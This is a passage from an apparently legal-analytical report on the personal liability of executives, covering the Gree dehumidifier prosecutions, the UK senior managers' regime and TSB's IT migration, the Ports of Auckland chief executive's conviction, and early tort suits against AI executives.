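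Loh, Chu and others met the Hong Kong manager in California on 19 September and recorded the meeting by agreement. The manager confirmed that the compressors could overheat and that the plastic around them did not meet the fire-resistance standard the company claimed for it. He wanted to delay a recall for six to nine months to protect sales, and argued that cooler weather would prevent most fires in the meantime. Loh replied that the defects were very significant and had important legal implications, and asked for time to think. On 21 September Loh again told the parent that Gree USA would report the danger. On 28 September he said it would do so if the two companies could not agree on a recall, but he did not report it.

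Gree USA kept selling. The figures below cover only the defective machines that it sold to retailers, and are minimums.

| Month | What Gree USA learned or did | Defective machines sold |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Its own tests and the parent's confirmed the danger | 24,999 |
| October 2012 | Customers reported new fires despite the cooler weather | 2,938 |
| November 2012 | An outside laboratory confirmed the overheating, and a lawyer advised Loh to report at once | 6,817 |
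| December 2012 | Loh discussed the laboratory's report with the parent in Hong Kong | 1,395 |
| January 2013 | Its insurer suggested a report and a recall | 7,609 |
| February 2013 | It still had not reported | 29,857 |
| March 2013 | It made a first report, which left out the defects | 6,025 |
| April 2013 | It made a fuller report, which denied that it had found a substantial hazard | 7,596 |
| **Total** | | **87,236** |

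Sales peaked in February, well after the lawyer's advice. In January the parent had told Gree USA in writing that its own tests showed the machines were not defective. That might have helped Loh and Chu had they known nothing else, but the parent gave no details and did not explain why every earlier test had found the opposite. The fuller report of 30 April called the machines "safe for use as intended", although a week earlier Chu had received another test result showing that the plastic failed the standard.

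The companies announced a recall of 2.2 million dehumidifiers on 12 September 2013, almost 14 months after Loh saw the video. Customers eventually reported more than 450 fires and over $19 million in property damage. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Loh and Chu received more than $6 million in bonuses for their work on dehumidifiers after the sales stopped.

Loh's emails can be read as those of a subordinate who tried to do the right thing but gave way to the parent company, or as bargaining, since he kept offering or threatening to report while he negotiated over who would pay. Neither reading gives him a defence. An officer who reports a danger to his superiors may have met the duty of oversight in Delaware, but section 15(b) requires a report to the regulator, and each warning Loh sent to China became evidence that he knew of the danger.

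### The verdict and the sentences

A grand jury indicted both men on 28 March 2019, according to Crowell & Moring's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* (2025). In November 2023, after a six-day trial, a jury convicted them both of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the CPSC, but acquitted them both of wire fraud.

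Each conviction carried up to five years in prison. Prosecutors asked for the combined maximum of ten years, and the defence asked for probation. On 16 June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, and Loh to 40 months and $12,000, with three years of supervised release for both. *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (Courthouse News Service, 2025) reports her finding that the men had cared more about their own reputation and financial security than about the risk to consumers.

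According to Courthouse News Service, Loh and Chu were not accountable for fires that happened before they knew for certain that the machines could burst into flames, or for fires after the recall. Prosecutors had linked the dehumidifiers to three deaths and one serious injury. One death occurred in 2019, in the home of an elderly woman who still had a recalled machine, and the injury occurred in 2014.

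The judgment in *USA vs. Charley Loh* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, required Loh to report to prison by 15 September 2025. Both men appealed their convictions and sentences to the Ninth Circuit, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). No decision on the appeals appears to have been reported.

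### What the companies paid

The Gree companies paid far more than the two men did. They agreed to a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016. Gree USA later pleaded guilty to failing to report and received a $500,000 criminal fine in April 2023. The fine was part of a $91 million criminal settlement that also required the group to compensate victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers*. The group had taken in about $39 million from selling dehumidifiers, defective or not, between September 2012 and April 2013.

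The Chinese parent avoided a conviction by signing a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the company keeps to its terms. Loh's lawyer called this a two-tier system of justice, because the parent had pressed Loh to delay and none of its own executives stood trial. A prosecutor answered that it was practically impossible to prosecute people who live in China. That explains why the only people prosecuted were the men in California, but it does not show that they were the most to blame.

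Prison was the main penalty for Loh and Chu, since their combined fines of $17,000 were very small compared with their bonuses. Prosecutors had wanted Loh alone to pay at least $250,000. They stopped trying to confiscate the proceeds because the financial records were too limited and they expected the Gree companies to pay the victims. Boeing's insurers had paid on behalf of its directors, but Loh and Chu had to serve their prison sentences themselves.

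A defunct New Jersey importer pleaded guilty to the same offence in 2025 for failing to report fires in its portable air conditioners. A judge imposed an $8 million criminal fine the following April (Varona, 2026, *Defunct NJ Biz Fined $8M For Selling Dangerous AC Units*). A fine has little effect on a company that no longer trades, which is one argument for prosecuting the people who ran it.

### Which products the two laws cover

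In these cases, the courts applied the *Park* rule under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so it covers food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics. Software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. A company that sells an AI program for finding tumours in scans could therefore break the Act, and so could an officer with authority to prevent the violation. A general-purpose chatbot is much less likely to count as a device, even if some people ask it about their symptoms, because the definition depends on intended use.

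The Consumer Product Safety Act covers articles that consumers use at home, at school or for recreation. It excludes several kinds of product that have their own regulators, including food, drugs, medical devices, cars and aircraft, so Boeing's officers had no duty under section 15(b) to tell the CPSC about the 737 MAX.

Software matters under this Act mainly when it makes a physical product dangerous. If a household robot ran on an AI model that sometimes made it knock children over, the companies that made and sold it would probably have to report the problem, and an officer who knowingly hid it could face prosecution. It is less clear whether the model's developer would have the same duty, because a court would first have to treat the model as a component of the robot. An AI service that people reach through a website is hard to describe as an article, so section 15(b) would probably not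 apply if its chief executive learned of a serious danger and told nobody.

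## Switching on a new bank computer system: TSB and the British rules for senior managers

The jury at John Park's trial had to decide whether his job made him responsible for a rodent-infested warehouse. British financial regulators avoid much of that difficulty because each bank has to record in advance which executive is responsible for what. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulators can fine the executive responsible for that area, but only after showing that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

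### Named people with written responsibilities

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in March 2016 as part of Britain's response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. It first covered banks and now covers most financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run it. The PRA tries to keep banks and insurers sound, and the FCA deals with how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

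The regulators designate certain posts as senior management functions, and at present must approve anyone before they start in one. Under the PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), every bank needs an approved chief executive, finance chief and chair. A bank needs approval for other posts, such as chief risk officer, only if someone does that job.

Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Some responsibilities come with the post. The bank must assign others from a list of 30, which includes complying with the rules on outsourcing. If two people share a post, both are accountable for all of it. Most non-executive directors are not senior managers. Those who chair the board or its main committees are senior managers, but they are accountable for that role and not for running the business.

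"Certification" is a separate rule that requires firms to check every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Conduct rules apply to nearly everyone, and senior managers have additional ones.

The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) gives three grounds for disciplining a senior manager: breaking the conduct rules, being knowingly concerned in the firm's breach, and breaching the duty of responsibility. Under the FCA's *Deciding whether to take action*, a manager breaches the duty of responsibility if the firm broke a requirement, the manager was responsible for the activities in which it did so, and the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A manager who took no part in the case against the firm can still dispute that the firm broke any requirement.

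### Why the regulators have to prove it

Parliament first enacted a harsher rule. If a bank broke a requirement, the law would have presumed the responsible senior manager guilty of misconduct unless they proved they had taken reasonable steps. In October 2015, before the regime started, the government announced that it would drop this presumption. The duty of responsibility replaced it on 10 May 2016, according to Brandman and Paley's *'Reasonable steps' for senior managers*.

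Critics had feared that the presumption would put good candidates off senior posts, and that those who took them would demand more pay or insurance to cover the risk. Mondaq's *Individual accountability the senior managers and beyond* reports these concerns but also notes that Germany already had a similar presumption and had used it successfully against executives.

In its *Bank of England Strengthening Accountability Brief*, the Building Societies Association (BSA) argued that the presumption was unfair because English law has long placed the burden of proof on whoever brings the case. It also thought the presumption unnecessary. In its view, regulators had rarely held individuals to account mainly because firms had never made clear who was responsible for what, and the new statements would fix that.

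The second argument has not held up well. Knowing whom to blame has not been enough to produce many cases. Banks have had to write down their executives' responsibilities since 2016, yet Mondaq's *The King's Speech* reported in May 2026 that there had been no cases under the duty of responsibility. The burden of proof may not be the reason, because the regulators also bear it when they enforce the conduct rules, and they have won cases under those.

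### How regulators judge reasonable steps

The FCA asks what a competent senior manager would have done at the time, in that individual's position and with that individual's responsibilities. It lists 18 considerations, which can be grouped as follows:

- what the job was, whether it was an executive one, how long the person had held it and how large and complex the business was
- whether the person weighed the available information carefully and reached a reasonable conclusion
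- what the person knew, or should have known, about regulators' concerns and possible breaches, and whether he or she dealt with them promptly
- whether the person delegated work to someone capable and senior enough, and then supervised it
- whether the person understood the business, which includes seeking proper explanations, getting independent expert opinion where appropriate, assessing risks before an expansion or restructuring and watching unusually profitable activities
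- whether the person examined the arrangements for managing risk on taking up the job and afterwards, and challenged or corroborated what others reported
- whether reporting lines were clear, staff were competent and systems and controls were adequate
- whether the person was properly informed before joining in a collective decision
- whether the person followed the law and, where appropriate, the firm's own procedures
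- whether responsibilities passed in an orderly way from one manager to the next

Constructive knowledge is therefore enough, as it is in wrongful trading. But the FCA will not discipline senior managers simply because something went wrong in their area, so they are in a better position than American food executives under the *Park* rule. They also don't bear the burden of proof, unlike directors who rely on the every-step defence.

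### TSB leaves the Lloyds system

The leading case on reasonable steps concerns TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. Lloyds Banking Group separated from TSB in 2014 but continued to run TSB's computer systems, which TSB could have used until 2024. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bid for TSB in March 2015 and expected to save money by moving it to a version of Sabadell's own system. The account below comes from the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), which records the penalty on Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer.

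Abarca had been a senior executive at Sabadell and had run SABIS, its computer-services company in Spain. He joined TSB in October 2015 and helped lead the move. TSB hired SABIS to design, build and operate the new system, so Abarca was responsible for supervising the company he had run. SABIS relied on 85 suppliers. TSB had no contracts with them and depended on SABIS to manage them.

TSB chose to move most of its customers' data and services in a single weekend, after which it would be practically impossible to return to the Lloyds system. The move was first planned for 5 November 2017. By September it was clear TSB would not be ready, and Abarca was instrumental in postponing the move. The new plan relied heavily on testing and contained 15 principles meant to reduce risk, but the project soon fell behind again. In January 2018 TSB's risk department warned that the bank would have to depart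 from three of those principles to be ready by April.

TSB also had warnings about SABIS. It had already moved some services, including cash machines and its mobile app, and all of them had problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some defects and that recovery from failures had been too slow. The same month, a report to the board included the concern that TSB still could not tell what risks it faced from SABIS and its suppliers. The early services improved somewhat in the new year, but TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could run the whole system.

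### The letter from SABIS

TSB asked SABIS for assurance that the new system would perform as agreed. SABIS replied in a letter to Abarca just over two weeks before the move.

| April 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 April | SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready |
| 5 April | SABIS wrote to Abarca that it expected to be ready. Three of the suppliers had replied, and some tests were unfinished |
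| 10 April | The fourth supplier replied. The board met to decide whether to commit to the move and give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system |
| 17 April | The remaining tests mentioned in the letter were complete, and Abarca signed his statement for the board |
| 18 April | The board received a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead |
| 20–22 April | TSB moved to the new system |

The heads of TSB's departments each had to attest that their part of the bank was ready. In an additional paragraph of his attestation, Abarca reported SABIS's confirmation that it would finish the work its contract required before the move and be ready to do the rest afterwards. He added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." Someone had put the SABIS letter in an online store of evidence, but it was not in the board's papers, so the directors relied on Abarca's paragraph.

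The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking did not work properly, and neither did technology in branches. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers. Some of the worst problems with online services eased within three days, but TSB did not resolve everything until 10 December. The direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

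### What Abarca should have checked

The PRA found that Abarca had broken Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business meets regulatory requirements, in this case the rules on outsourcing. The PRA described the confirmations from SABIS and its suppliers as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations". All but one also mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. Abarca knew that work was outstanding, but between receiving the letter and signing his attestation he did not ask SABIS for an updated confirmation or for further formal assurance from the suppliers.

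He also relied on the suppliers' replies without checking whether SABIS had examined them critically. A supplier might tell SABIS that its equipment could handle the expected number of customers, and SABIS might pass that on to TSB, without anyone at SABIS or TSB looking at the test results. TSB had to supervise what SABIS did, even though SABIS had engaged the suppliers under contracts that met the regulator's rules. Abarca was not entitled to trust SABIS more because it belonged to the same group. The PRA had already fined TSB partly for relying too much on SABIS for that reason.

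A new letter might not have prevented the failure. The tests that SABIS had mentioned were complete by 17 April, so SABIS could have written that day to say so, and the system would still have failed. The PRA's other criticism, that Abarca should have ensured that TSB reassessed SABIS once the early services went wrong, is therefore stronger. That lapse dated from late 2017, when TSB had more time to act. The PRA concluded that his failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it did not have to show that better checks would have prevented it, because the rule concerns the steps a manager takes.

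Abarca had supported the earlier delay, and the PRA accepted that he and TSB had always intended to wait until the bank was ready. It did not find that he had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly. But it held that his conduct was outside "the range of reasonable responses" for a chief information officer. This standard leaves managers some room for honest disagreement, as the business judgment rule does, but the regulator still examines whether their response was reasonable.

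Abarca relied on SABIS much as the BHS directors relied on their accountants, but SABIS had a direct interest in declaring its own work ready.

### What Abarca and TSB paid

To set an individual's fine, the PRA starts with a percentage of the person's annual income that depends on how serious the breach was. Abarca had earned £777,357 in the relevant tax year. The PRA applied 15%, which gave £116,600, and made no adjustment for his cooperation or for deterrence. A 30% discount for settling early reduced the fine to £81,620, a little over a tenth of that year's income. The PRA confiscated nothing because it had no evidence that he had gained from the breach.

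The FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023). The total of £48.65 million was almost 600 times Abarca's fine. His fine probably mattered to the bank only as a warning to its other executives. The published finding may have mattered more to Abarca than the money.

Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's findings. The PRA also didn't need to establish when he learned of the risk, because it was punishing a failure to supervise, not measuring a loss. It treated the breach as lasting for all or parts of the period from 7 March 2016, when the regime began, to 22 April 2018.

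### Few cases in ten years

Abarca was the first person the PRA took action against for breaking the Senior Manager Conduct Rules, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023). The second such case on reasonable steps concerned Hunter, a former bank chief executive who at various times had also done some or all of the work of the chief risk officer and the finance chief. A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps* notes that the PRA considered separately what it expected of him in each role, and takes this as a sign that responsibility for failed controls is unlikely to rest with a single senior manager.

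The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022, and Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the senior managers certification regime* predicted more fines within one or two years. That forecast seems to have been too high. Mondaq's May 2026 article reported no noticeable rise in enforcement against individuals, at least in public perception, although it described the regime as good at making responsibilities clear. Only two cases on reasonable steps have concluded, and none under the duty of responsibility, which is few for a regime that covers most of the financial sector. Still, penalties are an incomplete measure of the regime, because they don't count managers who take more care for fear of a fine.

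### The crime of causing a bank to fail

Parliament also created a criminal offence for the most serious cases. Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* came into force on 7 March 2016, the same day as the senior managers' regime. Prosecutors have to prove five things beyond reasonable doubt:

1. The accused was a senior manager of a bank, building society or large investment firm of the kind that the PRA regulates.
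2. He or she took or agreed to a decision about how that institution, or another in its group, should carry on its business, or failed to take available steps to prevent the decision.
3. At the time of the decision, he or she was aware of a risk that carrying it out might cause the institution to fail.
4. His or her conduct fell "far below" what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.
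5. Carrying out the decision did cause the institution to fail.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, an unlimited fine or both.

Suppose a small bank's risk officer warns that a loan to one property developer is so large that the bank would collapse if the developer defaulted. The chief executive approves it anyway, the developer defaults and the bank fails. The chief executive knew of the risk, and a jury might well decide that approving the loan fell far below the proper standard. The finance chief, who had read the warning and said nothing at the meeting, could be guilty too. But if a general property crash would have ruined the bank even without the loan, prosecutors might not be able to prove that the decision caused the failure.

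The section requires awareness of the risk at the time of the decision. If the risk officer discovers the danger a month after the bank has made the loan, and the chief executive does nothing, the section applies only if a court treats doing nothing as a new decision. An offence meant for reckless bankers may therefore not cover an executive who learns of a serious risk and carries on. The duty of responsibility has no such gap, since it requires reasonable steps to stop a continuing breach.

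On the day the offence took effect, the newspaper article *Jail bankers for failure?* (City A.M., 2016) called it an "unworkable paper tiger". No prosecution under section 36 appears to have been reported since. A prosecution is possible only when a bank fails, which is rare, and even then the need to prove both awareness and causation makes a conviction difficult. The offence could not have applied to TSB, because the bank survived.

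### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government now wants to reduce the regime's burden on firms without weakening individual accountability. In July 2025 it and the two regulators set out to halve that burden. The Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports broad support among the 58 responses to its consultation, though a minority of respondents feared that some changes would weaken accountability.

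The first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. Firms now have up to six months to tell the regulators about changes to statements of responsibilities. They can also appoint a temporary senior manager if they apply for approval within 12 weeks. Previously, they had to obtain approval within that time. Larger changes need new legislation. The Financial Services and Markets Bill had passed the House of Lords and reached committee stage in the Commons by 27 November 2026, according to the UK Parliament's page on the bill.

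On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed using the new powers to abolish the certification of less senior staff. Certification and the senior managers' rules together cover about 139,000 people. The FCA estimates that firms' annual compliance costs of £434.5 million would fall by about 53% (Katten, *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms*, 2026). The regulators also proposed that, for some senior posts, including the head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee, larger firms would do their own checks and notify the regulator without waiting for approval. Lawyers have warned that this could let in unsuitable people, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

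The duty of responsibility would stay, and it would apply equally to people the regulators had not approved in advance. Firms would no longer have to routinely submit statements of responsibilities, but would have to keep them up to date and produce them on request. This change could matter in an investigation, because the FCA considers the statement first when deciding who was responsible for an activity. It can also use minutes, emails and recorded calls, which are harder for a firm to revise afterwards.

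The FCA proposes to abolish the category in which Abarca held his post, which covers executives with no other designated function. This would not exempt his successors, because responsibility for a bank's technology now belongs to the chief operations function. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains that the regulators would still approve chief operations officers in advance, because of the operational risks from AI and cyber incidents, and would reconsider this two years after the rules change. The regulators expect the new rules to take effect in the second half of 2027.

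## Knowing about a dangerous workplace: the chief executive of Ports of Auckland

In November 2024 a court found Tony Gibson, the former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, guilty of breaching the duty that New Zealand's workplace-safety law places on company officers themselves. A court there can convict an officer even if it does not convict the company, whereas British regulators can fine a bank executive under the duty of responsibility only if the bank itself broke a requirement. Maritime NZ, the regulator that prosecuted Gibson, describes the conviction as the first of an officer of a large New Zealand company in *Health and safety obligations highlighted in sentencing of former port chief executive* (2025). Earlier prosecutions had mostly concerned small companies whose officers were close to the daily work, according to Scoop's *Port Of Auckland CEO Conviction Sets New Health And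 Safety Precedent*.

### The duty of due diligence

Section 44 of New Zealand Parliament's *Health and Safety at Work Act 2015* requires officers to "exercise due diligence" to ensure that the business meets its own safety duties. The Act defines officers as directors and anyone else with significant influence over management, such as a chief executive. A court compares the officer with a reasonable officer in the same circumstances, taking account of the business and the person's position in it. Due diligence includes taking reasonable steps to:

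- keep up to date on workplace health and safety
- understand the company's operations and their general hazards
- ensure that the company has, and uses, suitable resources and processes to eliminate or minimise risks
- ensure that it has processes for learning of incidents and hazards and responding to them in time
- ensure that it has, and follows, processes for complying with the Act
- verify that the company really provides and uses these resources and processes

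Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer failed in their duty, but not that the failure was intentional or reckless. If the failure exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury, the maximum fine for an officer is NZ$300,000, whether or not anyone was hurt. There is also a lesser offence that does not require such a risk.

Under the previous law, officers were guilty only if they had taken part in the company's offence, approved it or gone along with it. A royal commission on the Pike River mine disaster, which killed 29 men in 2010, thought this did too little to make the people in charge ensure that safety systems worked.

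In *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand*, the High Court judgment on Gibson's appeal, Gault (2026) notes that the Act allows a court to convict an officer even when the company is not convicted. Suppose the chief executive of a sawmill never asks about safety, but a careful foreman fits a guard to every blade. The company may have fully complied with the Act, yet the chief executive could still be guilty of the lesser offence.

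### The death of Pala'amo Kalati

Ports of Auckland employed about 650 people, including about 250 stevedores, who load and unload ships. Pala'amo Kalati, 31, worked there as a lasher, securing containers to ships' decks with metal bars. Early on 30 August 2020, a supervisor told him and a colleague to secure some containers that the day shift had released by mistake. A crane was unloading the containers beside them.

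The port required everyone to stay at least three container widths (about 7.3 metres) from a working crane. Kalati was closer than that, and the crane driver could not see him. One of the containers the driver lifted was still locked to the one below. The lower container rose at one corner, broke free and crushed Kalati.

The company pleaded guilty to two offences. It admitted, among other things, that it had not set up clear exclusion zones around cranes, trained people properly to work near them or checked that they followed the rules. In the trial judgment, *Maritime New Zealand v Anthony Michael Gibson*, Bonnar (2024) took these failures as a starting point but held that they did not prove Gibson's guilt, because a company can break the law despite its officers' proper efforts.

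### Written rules and night-shift practice

On the night shift, lashers regularly broke the three-container rule. Some stood beside the spot where the crane was lowering a container so that they could secure it immediately. Lashers also often worked alone because it was faster, although the port required them to work in pairs. One lasher testified that anyone who followed the rules was the odd one out, and that supervisors sometimes ignored violations.

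The rule was also unclear. The lashers' training manual left it out, and workers and managers disagreed about how it applied. The trainers who observed lashers at work could choose their hours, and a manager estimated that 90% to 95% of them worked days, although half the port's work happened at night.

In reaching the verdict, Bonnar relied on repeated warnings that work at the port differed from what its rules required. Courts had already convicted the company four times while Gibson was chief executive, and he knew the facts of each case. The verdict did not depend on him knowing that lashers broke the rule at night.

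| Date | What the rules required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Safety rails in place, and no use of poles to free stuck container locks | A stevedore using a pole where there was no rail fell overboard and was seriously injured |
| October 2014 | Staying 1.4 metres away from edges | Stevedores habitually walked across a hatch lid, and one stepped off it and fell 2.78 metres |
| April 2017 to January 2018 | Keeping to harbour speed limits | The port's pilot boats exceeded them on at least 3,465 journeys, after the company misread an exemption |
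| August 2018 | Wearing seat belts and not using phones while driving | A night-shift driver called Dyer, who was doing neither, died when his container carrier tipped over |

The last case was the most relevant. In 2017 the port ran a project that reduced how often its carriers came close to tipping. It then stopped monitoring the alarms, and by the time Dyer died they were going off as often as before. Gibson said that a trainer had decided to stop the monitoring, and accepted that someone should have told him. Bonnar held that by late 2018 Gibson was on notice that the port had trouble monitoring how its people worked. This is similar to a knowledge date, except that Gibson had to know of a weakness in the company's checks rather than the particular danger that killed Kalati.

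In 2018 the accountants KPMG recommended measuring whether safety controls worked and making clear which executives were responsible for what. Gibson's monthly safety reports showed that both tasks were repeatedly delayed. A March 2019 report on the handling of loads included a warning that its incident figures were probably unreliable because staff did not report enough.

In 2019 Mick Lander, the manager in charge of stevedoring, ran a trial in which trainers coached groups of workers. Gibson agreed that it let managers see how the work was really done, but it ended after a few months. Lander proposed a permanent version in mid-2020, but his superiors did not act on it. Gibson could not remember whether he had heard of this proposal. Bonnar concluded that Gibson must have, given how prominent the trial had been.

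### The systems Gibson had put in place

Gibson had taken steps to improve safety. The port had a ten-person safety team, a computer system for reporting incidents, safety targets for managers and regular outside audits. Safety had the largest weighting in his performance agreement, at 30%. He held up to 30 workshops to hear from staff, and sometimes stayed late to talk to the night shift. When he saw lashers working beneath hanging containers, it "scared the living daylights" out of him, and the port built platforms that made the job safer. Bonnar accepted that such measures had improved safety, but was troubled that the port had recognised the danger to lashers only because Gibson happened to see it.

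The judge found several of the systems weaker in practice than on paper. The committee meant to oversee safety strategy appeared to have met only once in the 15 months covered by the charges. The port had no annual safety plan for either financial year concerned. The outside audits were limited in scope and mostly checked documents, so Gibson could not learn from them whether lashers kept away from cranes.

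Gibson had known for years how dangerous it was to work near a crane's load. He had looked into using satellite positioning or lasers to keep people away, but said the technology was not ready. Bonnar's strongest point was that Gibson had not considered simple physical barriers in the meantime. Soon after Kalati's death, the port banned lashers from the whole section of a ship where a crane was working and put cones, and later signs, at the entrances.

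The missing precaution was cheap, used no new technology and dealt with a danger that Gibson already recognised. These facts count against him even though, as Bonnar acknowledged, any missing precaution looks obvious in hindsight. The missed meetings and plans are weaker evidence, because a better-run committee might still have overlooked the night shift. Prosecutors had to show that Gibson's failures made it materially more likely that the company would break its own duty and expose stevedores to falling objects, but not that they caused the death.

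### The allegations that failed

The prosecution also accused Gibson of failing to ensure that there was a proper system for coordinating lashers and crane drivers. In March 2020 the port had divided its stevedores into separate crews to limit the spread of Covid-19. It did not have enough lashers' supervisors for every crew, so the person directing the crane also supervised the lashers. The company admitted that it had not properly assessed the risks of this change.

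Bonnar was not sure that Gibson had failed in his duty here. Managers had written the plan under great time pressure, and some experienced staff considered it safe, partly because the port had already worked that way when only one crane was unloading a ship. Other staff disagreed, but there was no evidence that their concerns had reached senior management. Before the trial, prosecutors had withdrawn a separate allegation about how the port received and responded to reports of hazards.

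### How far the head of a large company may rely on others

Gibson had ten direct reports, and Lander was three levels below him. Bonnar accepted that an officer in such a company does not have to take part in daily operations or do everything the company must do. Officers can delegate safety work to specialists, but must make sure that the specialists are competent and check regularly that they are doing the job. Officers also need to know enough about the work to question what they are told, and cannot assume that all is well because nobody has complained. A written policy is not enough unless someone checks that people follow it. British regulators expect much the same of senior bankers.

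Bonnar drew partly on older Australian cases. In one, the chief executive of a group with 1,600 employees at 80 sites received monthly safety reports and met the manager responsible for safety two or three times a week. After a worker died, a court still rejected his defence because he knew nothing about the dangerous chemicals being used. But the law then required him to prove that he had used "all due diligence". In *SafeWork NSW v Doble* (2024), decided under a newer law much closer to New Zealand's, the court acquitted an officer who had relied on a conscientious compliance manager. The prosecutors had not specified what else he should have done.

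On appeal, Gibson's lawyers argued that Bonnar had treated him as a stand-in for the company and had set the standard too high. Gault agreed with some of their criticisms. He thought the older Australian cases were of limited help and *Doble* was a useful example of the right approach. But he did not accept that Bonnar had forbidden officers to rely on others. Bonnar had objected only to officers simply relying on others, or assuming without proper enquiry that the company's systems worked. *Officers' due diligence* (2019), guidance from WorkSafe, the main workplace-safety regulator, also allows officers to rely on managers and experts if it is reasonable.

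Gibson's lawyers also complained that the court had no evidence of what executives at other ports were doing. Gault thought Bonnar had discounted such evidence too readily. It can help to show what is reasonable, but it cannot settle the question, because a whole industry may be careless. The gaps in the evidence are the least satisfactory part of the case. The prosecution's main expert on safety systems was an Australian accident investigator, none of Gibson's direct reports gave evidence, and neither judge saw the records in the port's incident-reporting system.

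Another worry was that Bonnar had held Gibson's "hands on" style against him. Gault agreed that a chief executive who visits the wharves should not face a higher standard than one with the same responsibilities who stays in the office. Otherwise officers could protect themselves by staying ignorant.

On appeal, the High Court upheld both the conviction and the sentence on 31 March 2026, according to maritimelaw.co.nz's *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand [2026] NZHC 813*. Gibson had to pay a fine of NZ$130,000, less than half the maximum, and NZ$60,000 towards the prosecution's costs. The Act bars insurance against its fines, so the cover that protected Boeing's directors would not have paid Gibson's fine.

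### Consent, connivance or neglect in Britain

Britain has no equivalent personal duty of due diligence. Under section 37 of its Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a director or manager is guilty if the company commits an offence with that person's "consent" or "connivance", or because of their "neglect". Consent means knowing what is happening and agreeing to it, while connivance means knowing and letting it continue. Neglect covers managers who did not know but should have done something. A convicted manager can go to prison for up to two years for the more serious offences.

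*R v P Ltd* (2007) was a prosecution of a company and its managing director after a child died in a fall from a forklift truck. The trial judge thought that neglect required the director to have at least turned a blind eye. The Court of Appeal held that this was too narrow, and that the question was whether the circumstances should have put him on inquiry, so that he would have checked whether proper safety procedures were in place.

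Gibson might well have been convicted under that test too, because the earlier convictions and the March 2019 report gave him good reason to check. The two laws differ more in a case like the sawmill's. The sawmill's chief executive would not be guilty in Britain, because section 37 applies only if the company has committed an offence.

### New Zealand's plan to separate governance from management

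In 2025 New Zealand's government announced plans to focus the Act on the most serious risks and to separate officers' duties of governance from the daily management of safety, which directors would leave to managers. Supporters argue that fear of prosecution draws boards into operational detail and encourages paperwork that protects directors more than workers. Trade unions opposed the wider reforms, arguing that they would weaken workers' protection.

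The proposed division would help part-time directors much more than chief executives. Gault accepted that governance and management are different responsibilities, but held that the board's ultimate oversight of safety did not relieve Gibson of his own duty as the senior manager. Maritime New Zealand did not charge any of the port's directors. Boards will depend even more on what their chief executive tells them about daily safety if the law directs them to leave it to managers.

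## Lawsuits that name AI executives as defendants

Gibson's fine went to the state, and the $237.5 million from the insurers of Boeing's directors went to Boeing. Injured people can also sue an officer directly for negligence or another tort (a civil wrong) and keep any damages they win. Dozens of claimants are now bringing such claims against Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether any AI executive was personally liable for such an injury.

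### Taking part in the wrong

Officers are liable for torts they personally directed or took part in, but not merely for holding the post. Most of the suits against Altman are in California, where the state supreme court's *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Assn* (1986) is a standard statement of this rule.

In 1980 the Village Green, a condominium complex of 92 buildings, suffered a wave of burglaries and robberies. After a burglary at her home in April, Frances T. and her neighbours repeatedly asked the board for better outdoor lighting. The board took no action, so she put up her own lights, which it ordered her to remove because they broke the complex's rules. The new lights shared a circuit with her other outside lights, so when she obeyed on 8 October by switching them off, the others went off too. That night an intruder raped and robbed her.

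A lower court dismissed Frances T.'s claims, but the Supreme Court of California revived her negligence claim against the owners' association and its directors, without deciding whether her account was true. It held that a claimant can sue directors who "specifically authorized, directed or participated in" the wrongful conduct, or who knew, or should have known, that a hazard under their control could injure the claimant and carelessly failed to deal with it. Frances T. alleged both, saying that the board had ordered the lights off and had known about the crimes and the poor lighting for months.

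The court relied partly on an earlier case about a sawmill. The sawmill's manager told the company's president that a line was badly secured and might fall, as it had before. The president did nothing, the line fell and injured someone, and the president was personally liable. The president would probably not have been liable if the manager hadn't reported the problem. Under the *Park* rule, the president of a food company could be convicted even without being told of a problem.

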